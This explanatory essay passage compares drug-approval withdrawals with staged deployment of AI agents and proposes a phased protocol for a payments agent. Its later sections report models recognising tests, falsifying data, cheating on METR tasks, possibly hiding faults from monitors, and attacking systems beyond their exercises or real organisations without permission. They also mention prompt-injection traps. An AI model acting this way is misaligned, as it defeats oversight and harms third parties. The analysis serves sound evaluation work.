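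The confirmatory trial, ESSENCE, enrolled 225 patients aged six to 13, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Sarepta reported in November 2025 that the trial had failed. The main endpoint was how fast a boy could climb four steps, and the difference between groups after 96 weeks was 0.06 steps per second (NeurologyLive, 2026). If the drugs did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial goal* adds that the company had changed the main endpoint from a six-minute walk about a year before the result.

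Sarepta responded by applying for full approval. Its applications rely on ESSENCE, further analyses done after seeing the data, and records of patients outside trials. On 30 June 2026 the FDA agreed to review them, with a decision due by 28 February 2027. Sarepta's *A Letter to the Duchenne Community* says this means the applications are complete, so agreeing to review them doesn't show that the FDA finds them persuasive. BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure* says the drugs could come off the market if the FDA refuses full approval.

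Sarepta reasonably points out that each drug suits only a small fraction of an already rare group of patients, and that the damage takes years, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect in 225 boys over 96 weeks. But analyses chosen after a trial fails are poor evidence, as Makena showed, and families who can get a drug may differ in many ways from those who cannot. Meanwhile, the drugs are still being sold. In the third quarter of 2026, these two and a third, similar drug brought in $240.3 million, about three-quarters of Sarepta's revenue from products (Sarepta, 2026). If the FDA keeps to its date, it will decide almost 16 months after the trial failed.

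Withdrawal can stall when there is no confirmatory result at all, as it did with midodrine. The FDA approved the drug in 1996 for people whose blood pressure falls so far when they stand up that they may faint. It raised their blood pressure, but nobody had shown that it improved their daily lives. In August 2010, after 14 years without adequate proof, the FDA proposed withdrawal. About 100,000 Americans had received prescriptions the year before, and no other drug was approved for the condition. Patients and doctors protested, and patients who felt better on the drug had a stronger public case than an agency without a finished study. Within weeks, the FDA backed down and let midodrine stay on sale while the research continued.

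Medicare did more than the FDA to end the use of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in June 2021. The drug removed clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain, but the evidence that this slowed the disease was contradictory. In 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, which left almost no market. In January 2024 the maker, Biogen, said it would drop Aduhelm and put the money into Leqembi, a similar drug with better evidence. Biogen also said it would end the confirmatory trial, so patients will probably never learn whether Aduhelm worked.

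### Permission that runs out in Japan

In all these American cases the approval lasted until somebody ended it. Since 2014 Japan has used a different rule for regenerative medicine, which covers treatments made from living cells and some gene therapies. If early evidence suggests that a product is safe and probably works, the company may get a *conditional and time-limited approval*, which lasts at most seven years. To keep selling the product after that, the company has to apply again with better evidence. If it doesn't, the approval lapses, and officials don't have to show that the product has failed.

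HeartSheet, from the company Terumo, was one of the first products approved this way. Doctors took muscle cells from a patient's thigh, grew them into thin sheets and laid these on the failing heart. The health ministry approved HeartSheet in September 2015, after a study of seven patients, and gave Terumo five years to collect more evidence, which it later extended to eight years. In July 2024 an expert committee concluded that Terumo had not shown that HeartSheet worked, and the company did not get full approval.

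Collategene, a gene therapy from AnGes, was meant to help new blood vessels grow and so heal leg ulcers caused by poor circulation. It received a five-year approval in March 2019. AnGes applied for full approval in 2023 but withdrew the application in June 2024 because its later study had not reproduced the earlier results.

Japan's rule rightly put the burden of proof on the companies. Terumo and AnGes needed new evidence to keep their products on the market, and they did not have it. But the rule did not make withdrawal quick. HeartSheet kept its permission for almost nine years, longer than Zepzelca or Avastin lasted, partly because of the extension and partly because a product can stay on sale while officials consider an application filed in time.

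A firm deadline would also have drawbacks. The results of Makena's trial came out eight years after approval, so even the full seven years would have run out first. Officials would then have had to choose between extending the approval and removing a drug that might work. Late trials do warrant some suspicion, though. Healio reports that cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival reached regular approval in a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.7 years for those whose trials did not.

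### Which explanations hold up

The cases differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Drug | Result | Did the company agree? | Other revenue from the drug | Alternatives for patients | Who had to act | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zepzelca | Two failed trials, the first at a lower dose | Yes, after the second | 30–40% of US sales | Imdelltra, by 2025 | Jazz, then the FDA | 110 days from second failure, nearly 6 years from first |
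| Tecentriq (bladder cancer) | Failed | Yes | Several other cancers | More by 2021 than in 2017 | Roche, then the FDA | 47 months from failure |
| Blenrep | Failed | Yes, within days | None | Other myeloma drugs | GSK, then the FDA | About 3 months from failure |
| Avastin (breast cancer) | Smaller effect, no longer survival | No | Several other cancers | Chemotherapy | FDA | 11 months from proposal |
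| Makena | Failed | No | None | No approved drug | FDA | 4 years from failure, 30 months from proposal |
| Pepaxto | Failed, with signs of harm | No | None | Few after so many earlier treatments | FDA | 7 months from proposal |
| Sarepta's two drugs | Failed, benefit still possible | No | None | Few | FDA | Undecided |
| Midodrine | No adequate proof by 2010 | No withdrawal to agree to | None | No approved drug | FDA | Stayed on sale |
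| Aduhelm | Trial abandoned | Company's own choice | None | Leqembi | Biogen | Under 3 years from approval |
| HeartSheet | Not shown to work | No, it sought full approval | None | Other heart failure care | Terumo | Almost 9 years from approval |
| Collategene | Early result not repeated | Yes, in the end | None | Other ulcer care | AnGes | 5 years from approval |

Of the factors in the table, the company's consent has the best evidence of affecting speed. A company that agrees can complete a withdrawal in about three months, while the FDA, after deciding to force a withdrawal, needed at least seven months to overcome a company that refused. But consent partly depends on the other factors. Jazz defended its drug's approval in 2022 but agreed to withdraw it in 2026, when the drug had failed at the right dose and was losing patients to a competitor.

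The cases also suggest that the availability of alternatives affects how quickly a drug is withdrawn. Midodrine and Makena were the only approved drugs for their conditions. Midodrine stayed on sale for years after its evidence was due, and Makena for years after the evidence had turned against it. The FDA cited the lack of alternatives as a reason for keeping Zepzelca, and Roche cited a change in the available treatments when it withdrew Tecentriq for bladder cancer. Because the FDA and Roche stated these reasons themselves, the conclusion depends less on inference from a handful of dates.

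A clear result speeds withdrawal less than one might expect. Makena's withdrawal took four years, even though its trial was large and the result was clear. Speed seems to depend on whether anyone can blame the trial for the result. The wrong dose in ATLANTIS gave Zepzelca more than five extra years on the market. Among companies that eventually agreed to withdraw their drugs, the longest delays came from replacing a failed trial with a new one.

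Companies may give up one use more readily when they can keep selling the drug for others, but with so few cases this is a guess. Jazz and several of the companies on the FDA's list fit the pattern. However, Genentech fought to keep Avastin's breast cancer approval while selling the drug for several other cancers, and GSK gave up Blenrep's only use within days. Any estimate of the 2022 law's effect is also a guess, because Pepaxto is the only contested drug to have gone through the new procedure, and its maker had already stopped selling it.

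The Sarepta decision will not settle much about what makes withdrawal slow, because a long delay would fit each of four explanations: the result is unclear, the company refuses to give in, families have few other options, and most of the company's product revenue comes from these two drugs and a third like them.

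## What would the stages be for an AI agent?

A drug's dose is a single number, such as 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent has at least five parts: which tools and accounts the agent may use, whether anyone can undo its actions, how long it runs before a person checks on it, how many copies are running, and who gets hurt if it fails.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents go wrong, gives a similar list: agents act over many steps, reach outside systems through their tools, and often go a long time between human checks, so one error can lead to others before anybody notices. The review also sorts uses of agents into four tiers by how bad a failure would be. Drafting that a human reviews is in the lowest tier, and managing a financial account is in the second highest, where the harm is serious but recoverable. The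 building firm's payments agent would therefore climb two tiers in moving from drafting payments to running the account.

| Part of the exposure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and accounts | Reads invoices | Adds new payees and moves money between accounts |
| Undoing an action | The bookkeeper deletes a draft | The bank has already sent the money |
| Time before review | One invoice | One month |
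| Copies running | One firm | 5,000 firms |
| People at risk | The owner | Staff waiting for wages, suppliers, other firms |

The most money an agent could misdirect before a review is the payment limit multiplied by the number of payments a day, the days between reviews, and the number of copies. An agent that makes two payments a day of up to $200, with a check every evening, can lose at most $400. If the limit rises to $2,000 and the check becomes monthly, it can lose $120,000. With a copy at each of 5,000 firms, the total is $600 million. This worst case assumes that every payment goes wrong, which is very unlikely, but it shows how quickly a few modest-looking changes can increase the possible loss.

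### One change at a time

Suppose the owner of the building firm makes three changes in the same week. She raises the agent's limit from $200 to $2,000, lets it pay new suppliers, and starts checking its work once a month instead of every day. A month later she finds that it has paid one supplier twice. It may have mistaken the second instalment of a large invoice for a new bill, or had trouble with a supplier it had never paid before, or made a small mistake in its records that grew because nobody corrected it. She can't tell which change caused the error, because there are eight possible combinations of the three changes and she has tried only two, none of them and all of them. She has to reverse all three or guess.

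The FDA faced the same problem with Zepzelca, whose first confirmatory trial used a different dose from the approved treatment and added a second drug.

Changing one thing at a time is slower, and it can miss problems that appear only when two permissions are combined. A developer with thousands of customers can partly avoid these drawbacks by randomly assigning different combinations of permissions to different firms.

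Each change also has to stay in place long enough for its failures to show. An unpaid supplier, for example, may wait a month before complaining. An owner who widens the agent's permissions every week would repeat the mistake of the Northwick Park clinic, which started its infusions ten minutes apart.

### A protocol for the payments agent

The protocol below is an untested illustration, and a real one would need different numbers. It assumes a developer that sells the agent to small firms, each of which has it handle about two payments a day. A *serious error* is a payment to the wrong party, a payment wrong by more than $100, or any action the agent had no permission to take. The monitoring committee is independent of the developer, like the one that stopped the torcetrapib trial.

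| Stage | Limits | Endpoint | Sample | Stop if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed simulation | Invented invoices, a fake bank, no outside connection | Serious errors, including on planted frauds | 3,000 invoices, 500 with traps | The agent acts without permission | Outside testers |
| 2. Proposals only | Real invoices at 50 firms; the bookkeeper makes every payment | Serious errors in drafts | 300 drafts | One serious error | Developer, with each owner's consent |
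| 3. Small reversible payments | Under $200, known suppliers, a day's delay, every payment checked | Serious errors, including those caught in time | 3,000 payments, then 60 days for complaints | One serious error | Monitoring committee |
| 4. Sampled review | 500 firms; one payment in ten checked; limit $200, later $2,000 | Serious errors found by checks or complaints | 30,000 payments at each limit, then 60 days for complaints | Two serious errors, or one unauthorised action | Monitoring committee |
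| 5. Randomised comparison | Stage 4 permissions at half of 400 new firms | Money lost and hours of work saved | Six months, about 72,000 payments in each group | Losses cross a line set in advance | Regulator, on the committee's advice |
| 6. Monitored general use | Stage 4 permissions, with a cap on total daily payments | Serious errors per 10,000 payments | Permanent random checks | The rate rises above the level in stage 5 | Regulator |

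The traps in stage 1 include duplicate invoices, altered bank details and text that tells the agent to pay someone else. Agents can mistake words in a document for an instruction from their user. Syed and colleagues cite a test in which planted instructions succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. A simulation can reveal such failures without putting real money at risk, although an agent that passes there may behave differently when the money is real.

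In stage 2 the bookkeeper works out each payment before seeing the agent's draft. If she saw the draft first, she would be tempted to approve anything that looked reasonable. The agent can't do much damage because she still makes every payment, so it is fairly safe to leave the decision to the developer and the owners. From stage 3 onwards, the developer has too much to gain from a favourable verdict to share in the decision.

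The payments in stage 3 are reversible only because they are delayed. A bank transfer is often hard to get back once sent, but the bookkeeper can cancel one scheduled for tomorrow. An error she catches in time still counts, because it would have cost money without her.

In stage 4, the developer first lets more firms join while every payment is still checked, then reduces the checks to one payment in ten, and finally raises the limit.

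Sampled review can miss many errors before it finds one. If somebody checks one payment in ten, each error has a 10% chance of being found, so on average there will be ten errors by the time a check finds one. The checks have a 59% chance of missing all of the first five. Complaints may reveal some of the missed errors, but a supplier who was overpaid may not report it. Stage 4 therefore needs 30,000 payments at each limit to get 3,000 checked ones, the same number as in stage 3.

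A developer would most like to skip the randomised comparison, because by then the agent has a long record that looks good. But without a comparison group, we can't tell whether five serious errors in 10,000 payments is better or worse than what a bookkeeper achieves when she approves every payment herself. Syed and colleagues warn that people tire of approving things and trust the machine too much. The agent's record may also look good partly because the firms that volunteered first keep tidier books than most.

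In stage 5, half of the firms therefore keep approving each payment, and auditors later check both groups without knowing which is which. The comparison has to be large because serious errors are rare. If supervised firms make five serious errors per 10,000 payments, each group needs about 63,000 payments for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Errors tend to cluster in a few badly organised firms, which increases the number of payments needed.

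Stage 5 also tests whether independence is worth having. If unsupervised payments save the bookkeeper only ten minutes a week, the owner may reasonably decide to keep approving each payment.

After these stages, the agent may pay known suppliers up to $2,000, but it still may not manage the account or add new payees. Each of those permissions would need its own tests. Stages 2 to 5 would take about a year even if nothing went wrong. If al-Qareh is right that a model is out of date in six months, the developer would have replaced it before the comparison ended. The last two stages also require a regulator that can refuse approval, which the United States does not have for AI agents.

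### What 300 clean drafts prove

An agent leaves stage 2 after 300 drafts without a serious error. By the rule of three, the developer can then be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%.

Whether a 1% rate of serious errors is acceptable depends on how many payments the agent makes. The 50 firms in the test make about 100 payments a day between them, so the agent would make about one serious error a day, which a bookkeeper will probably catch. In general use, 5,000 firms would make 10,000 payments a day, and the same agent would make 100 serious errors a day. Volume is therefore part of the dose, and a test that justifies a small dose may provide almost no support for a large one.

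The rule of three can be turned round to give a cap on volume. If the developer will tolerate at most E serious errors a day, and the agent has completed n checked tasks without one, then the daily volume should be at most

E × n / 3

If E is 1, the 300 clean drafts support 100 payments a day, which is what the 50 firms produce. The 3,000 clean payments in stage 3 support 1,000 a day, or 500 firms. To reach 10,000 a day, the developer needs 30,000 clean tasks, or about 900,000 if it wants no more than one serious error a month.

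One error changes the sum. With a single serious error in 300 drafts, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Like the 3+3 rule for cancer drugs, this test can fail good agents and pass bad ones. An agent with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, will fail about 26% of the time because it makes at least one serious error in 300 drafts. An agent with a rate of 0.5% will pass 22% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 1% will pass 5% of the time. If the developer of that last agent may retry with 300 fresh drafts after each failure, the chance of passing within ten attempts rises to about 40%. The protocol should therefore count failed attempts and become stricter after each one. All of these figures assume that errors are independent and that future invoices resemble the ones in the test. Both assumptions are less reliable for software than for patients.

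### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is already running something like this with real patients. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a 12-month agreement signed in late 2025 lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions in the state. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, patients confirm that they are in Utah, and the system reads their prescription history and asks them medical questions. It then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The scheme covers 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections, and a doctor must have written the original prescription.

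Accounts of the stages in Utah's AI prescription program differ. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, says that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system handles that class by itself. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) says that in the first stage, which Utah calls Phase One, a doctor checks every decision before it goes to the pharmacy, and that in the second stage doctors would check decisions afterwards. The two accounts may be compatible if "by itself" only means that nobody checks beforehand.

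Utah's agreement with another company, Legion Health, is more explicit. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a doctor to check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI must match the doctor's decision more than 98% of the time. Doctors check the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. After that, they check a random sample every month. The system must hand a patient to a human at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect, or if the patient asks. These terms closely resemble stages 2 to 4 of the payments protocol, except that they don't include a comparison group.

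Legion's first requirement allows four disagreements in 250. If doctors would disagree with 2% of the system's decisions in the long run, it would still pass 44% of the time. The second requirement allows nine disagreements in 1,000, and the same system would pass less than 1% of the time. Together the requirements work well as a filter, but the second check happens after the prescriptions have gone out. By the time such a system failed, it would have made about 20 decisions that a doctor would not have made.

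TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports Doctronic's results after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought this was right in 69% of them and too cautious in 31%. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

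An agreement rate of 91% would fall far short of Legion's first requirement, because it means about 22 disagreements in 250 recommendations and Legion is allowed only four. It is also well below the 99.2% that Doctronic had reported to the state from its own review of 500 urgent care cases, although that was a different task. But a doctor may want a blood test without having found the prescription dangerous, and the figures do not show how many of the 9% would have harmed anyone.

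A doctor's agreement is also only a surrogate endpoint for the outcome that matters, whether patients stay well, which the results TechTarget reports do not cover. The doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient has new kidney trouble and the system never asks about it, the doctor may approve the same bad renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses part of this problem by evaluating whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health records.

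Utah's medical licensing board wanted the pilot suspended. In a letter of 20 April, a majority of its members wrote that overseeing refills is a job for licensed practitioners and that the state had not consulted them. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had said in March, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths." The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a good answer for the first stage, but it no longer applies once the second stage begins and doctors stop reviewing every decision.

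Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, said in JAMA Health Forum that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. She also fears "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after its adoption, with much less scrutiny than the tool first received.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each of these agreements a "controlled test". The pilot does have a narrow list of drugs, a review requirement and an expiring permission granted by a public body rather than the company. But a controlled drug trial has a control group, and the pilot's reported results include no patients who renewed their prescriptions in the ordinary way. The office that makes the decisions also relaxes rules for AI companies. It says it has no stake in any company's success, but a monitoring committee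 that had no part in setting up the pilot would be more convincing.

### Learner plates for medical AI

Britain is considering stages for medical AI in general. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body set up by the medicines regulator, the MHRA, published its report on 10 September 2026. Under its proposal, hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the regulator would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to learner drivers' L-plates. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early users could be healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI.

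The comparison fits in one respect, because a learner drives on real roads with someone beside him who can intervene. But a learner must also pass a test with a known standard, and the MHRA's announcement gives no sample size, pass mark or stopping rule. The proposal is closer to conditional approval than to phased trials, because patients would depend on the product while its maker collected the missing evidence. The studies could easily be late, as they often are under conditional approval.

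Supervision also takes staff. Jennifer Dixon heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner. She said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). However, the regulator has promised only to "explore" staged authorisation. A full timetable is due by spring 2027. The law stays the same for now, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

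### How many medical systems reach the top

Medical researchers already have an informal series of stages for AI. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) sorts 8,532 registered studies into five stages.

| Step | What the AI does | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Analyses old records | 3,259 |
| Silent evaluation | Analyses live cases, but doctors do not see its output | 1,802 |
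| Decision support | Advises doctors or patients in a trial | 3,368 |
| Workflow-integrated deployment | Works as a routine part of care | About 100, together with the top step |
| Semi-autonomous operation | Changes treatment without approval of each change | 6 or 184, depending on the count |

Only six studies carry the label for the top step. When Rokach instead classified studies by how independently the system acts, he found 184, about 2% of the total. He considers this figure more reliable because the labels were inconsistent. Language models did most of the sorting, and some of the results look odd, such as a higher count of studies in ear, nose and throat medicine than in cancer. The exact numbers may be wrong, but only a large error would change the conclusion that very few systems are at the top.

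Most of the 184 (125) control blood glucose in people with diabetes. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, a program adjusts the insulin, and the sensor soon shows whether the adjustment worked. Most of the others also follow a signal that a machine can read continuously, such as blood oxygen or the depth of anaesthesia. The payments agent has no comparable signal. The bank balance shows that money has left the account, but not whether the right person received it, and the owner may not find out for weeks. If medicine is any guide, AI agents will gain independence first in tasks where mistakes show up quickly.

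One registered trial makes the comparison missing from Utah's results by randomly assigning patients having a surgical abortion to sedation controlled by either an AI system or experienced anaesthetists. Most medical AI studies are too small to reveal rare harm. Rokach puts the median at 193 participants. Even if none of those 193 suffered a particular injury, that injury could still affect one patient in 64.

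### What OpenAI has done

AI developers have also begun to restrict and restore access in steps. In July 2026 OpenAI paused an internal model designed for long-running tasks and later restored access with monitoring. This resembles a clinical hold followed by a closely watched restart, and it applied to the model's use inside the company, before any question of sale. But OpenAI decided both when to stop and when to resume, whereas the FDA makes both decisions in a clinical hold and the sponsor has to satisfy it.

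OpenAI limited exposure differently when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. It kept the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, Axios reported, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Early drug trials also start with a few selected people. A phased trial would add a fixed number of uses, a definition of failure and an independent judge before more people got the same access.

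The restriction also applies to what the model will do and for whom, but it does not limit how much the model may do unsupervised. A tester with full access might approve every command, while a building firm with the public version could give it access to the company's bank account and check the statement once a month.

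## Can test results predict how an agent behaves once trusted?

Before the payments agent handles real money, it has to behave well in a simulation with invented invoices and a fake bank. The owner of the building firm wants to know what it will do with her own account when nobody checks it for a month. Good conduct in the test is therefore a surrogate endpoint, like tumour shrinkage in a drug trial, and it may not predict the outcome she cares about. Unlike a drug, the agent may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

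### When a surrogate is valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a trial that measured only the surrogate to give the right answer about whether the treatment affects the real outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns this into four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the outcome that matters.
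2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome correlate.
4. After accounting for the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose heart patients on a drug and similar untreated patients both have two irregular beats an hour. If irregular beats are a valid surrogate for death, both groups should die at the same rate. If more of the treated patients die, the drug must be affecting their risk of death in a way that the count of beats does not capture.

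Meeting the third condition is not enough. Safety test scores may correlate with mistakes at work because careful AI models both score well and make few mistakes. A developer could then raise a careless model's score by training it on the test questions, and the model would go on making the same mistakes.

Few surrogates fully meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* says it is "of limited usefulness in practice". A small trial can seem to satisfy the fourth condition only because it has too few patients to detect the treatment's other effects.

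The standard is still useful for thinking about agents. The treatment is whatever a developer does to make the agent safer, and the outcome is the number of serious errors in unreviewed work. The fourth condition requires that two agents with the same test score make serious errors at the same rate, however their developers achieved that score.

### The drugs that stopped irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. People who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s it seemed sensible to suppress the extra beats with drugs. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study of 35 patients in which a single injection of flecainide, one such drug, stopped every extra beat in every patient for between one hour and a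 full day.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient. The main comparison included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the drugs had already passed the surrogate test in everyone compared.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports results for flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, in 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Researchers assigned 755 of them to one of the drugs and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 4.5. The risk of death from a disturbed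 heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high.

According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, researchers then compared a third drug with a placebo and stopped that trial too in 1992, because more patients had died on the drug than on the placebo.

The extra beats did predict death, but removing them did not prevent it. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the additional deaths to the scars and poor blood supply left by a heart attack. These drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can reduce the extra beats but can also trigger a fatal rhythm in a scarred heart. Counting extra beats measures only the benefit. Torcetrapib later failed in a similar way, improving cholesterol while more patients died.

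Without the placebo group, doctors might have gone on prescribing the drugs for years, because survivors of heart attacks often die suddenly anyway.

Both reviews of flecainide's use in heart disease argue that doctors became too cautious about the drug after CAST. The trial studied people who had had heart attacks, but guidelines warned against flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. Evidence that a surrogate does or doesn't predict outcomes applies only to the patients and treatment studied. Similarly, showing that a test predicts how an agent drafts payments would not show that it predicts how the same agent moves money between accounts.

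### An agent can recognise a test

Researchers in drug trials don't tell patients or doctors who is taking the drug, because people behave differently when they know. The drug itself cannot detect the trial, so it acts the same way in a volunteer as in a similar patient who got it from a pharmacy. But an AI agent reads its instructions and surroundings, and either may reveal that the situation is artificial. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test.

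*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than its older ones.

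These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, but not whether it would think about the matter unprompted or act on it. Other researchers look for awareness in the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, during the training of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

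Newer models still show awareness that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found this awareness in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of test runs at one setting, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

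A little arithmetic shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose an agent recognises a share *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, whatever it would have done otherwise. Only the remaining tests reveal anything about its ordinary conduct. After n tests without a serious error, the rule of three then puts the true error rate below about

3 / [n(1 − a)]

If the agent recognises none of the 3,000 clean invoices as fake, the limit is 0.1%. If it recognises 90% of them, they count as no more than 300, and the limit rises to 1%. The limit could be higher still if the agent mainly recognises the traps, because the ordinary invoices give it little opportunity to misbehave.

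This is a worst case, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. Nobody knows the right value of *a*. Written reasoning gives only a minimum for it, because a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. A test can also make an agent look worse than it is, if the agent behaves worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

### Three scores from the same runs

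People who can all see what an agent did may still disagree on how to score it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the agent completes half the time.

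Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using prohibited methods. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested the same way. Sol's score depended mostly on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
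| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Fixing a rule in advance, as drug trials do, stops a developer from picking the most flattering number, and METR did have a usual rule. But we still can't tell from that rule whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. A similar problem could arise with the payments agent, which might pay the right supplier the right amount by using a password that nobody gave it. That would count as a success if we only counted correct payments, so the protocol treats any unauthorised action as a serious error.

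METR was measuring ability, but it also considered Sol's conduct. It found Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR said it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

About ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which showed far fewer faults in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. That doesn't show that Astra was hiding anything, and OpenAI's evidence of evasion came largely from experiments in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. But a better score could now mean either that a model has fewer faults or that its faults are harder to detect, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

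### A simulated adverse-event rate

Tests give stronger evidence of what an agent can do than of what it won't do. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two versions of Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many reasons why a real company might be harder to attack, including that the simulation had no human defenders. Still, both versions of Astra did break into the simulated network, and they could not have done so merely by recognising that it was a test. Restraint is harder to demonstrate because an agent that holds back in a test may act differently when it thinks the stakes are real or when its instructions are less clear.

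Before OpenAI released Astra in September, AISI tested the model's restraint by giving it difficult security exercises in a simulation and recording how often it carried out a complete attack on software outside the exercise. This is equivalent to the adverse-event rate in a drug trial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

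AISI measured the 29.2% rate with safeguards designed to block such behaviour switched off, in exercises built around situations in which earlier models had misbehaved, so it is not the share of Astra's real jobs that would end in an attack. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. In an early version of the test, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

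Astra also often considered whether the exercise was a simulation. The result is much less alarming if it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, but an agent that mistakes a real system for a simulated one could still do harm. Anthropic's Claude models had earlier made this mistake. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had accidentally been connected to the real internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

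The behaviour also occurs outside simulations. In July 2026 AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with live internet access. In 10 of the runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, which AISI treated as a security incident. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took the other two. OpenAI points out that the testers had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The 8% figure does not show that the simulated rates were roughly accurate, because the models and conditions were different. AISI also designed the simulation after seeing real cases of this kind, so its results are weak evidence that a test can predict such behaviour.

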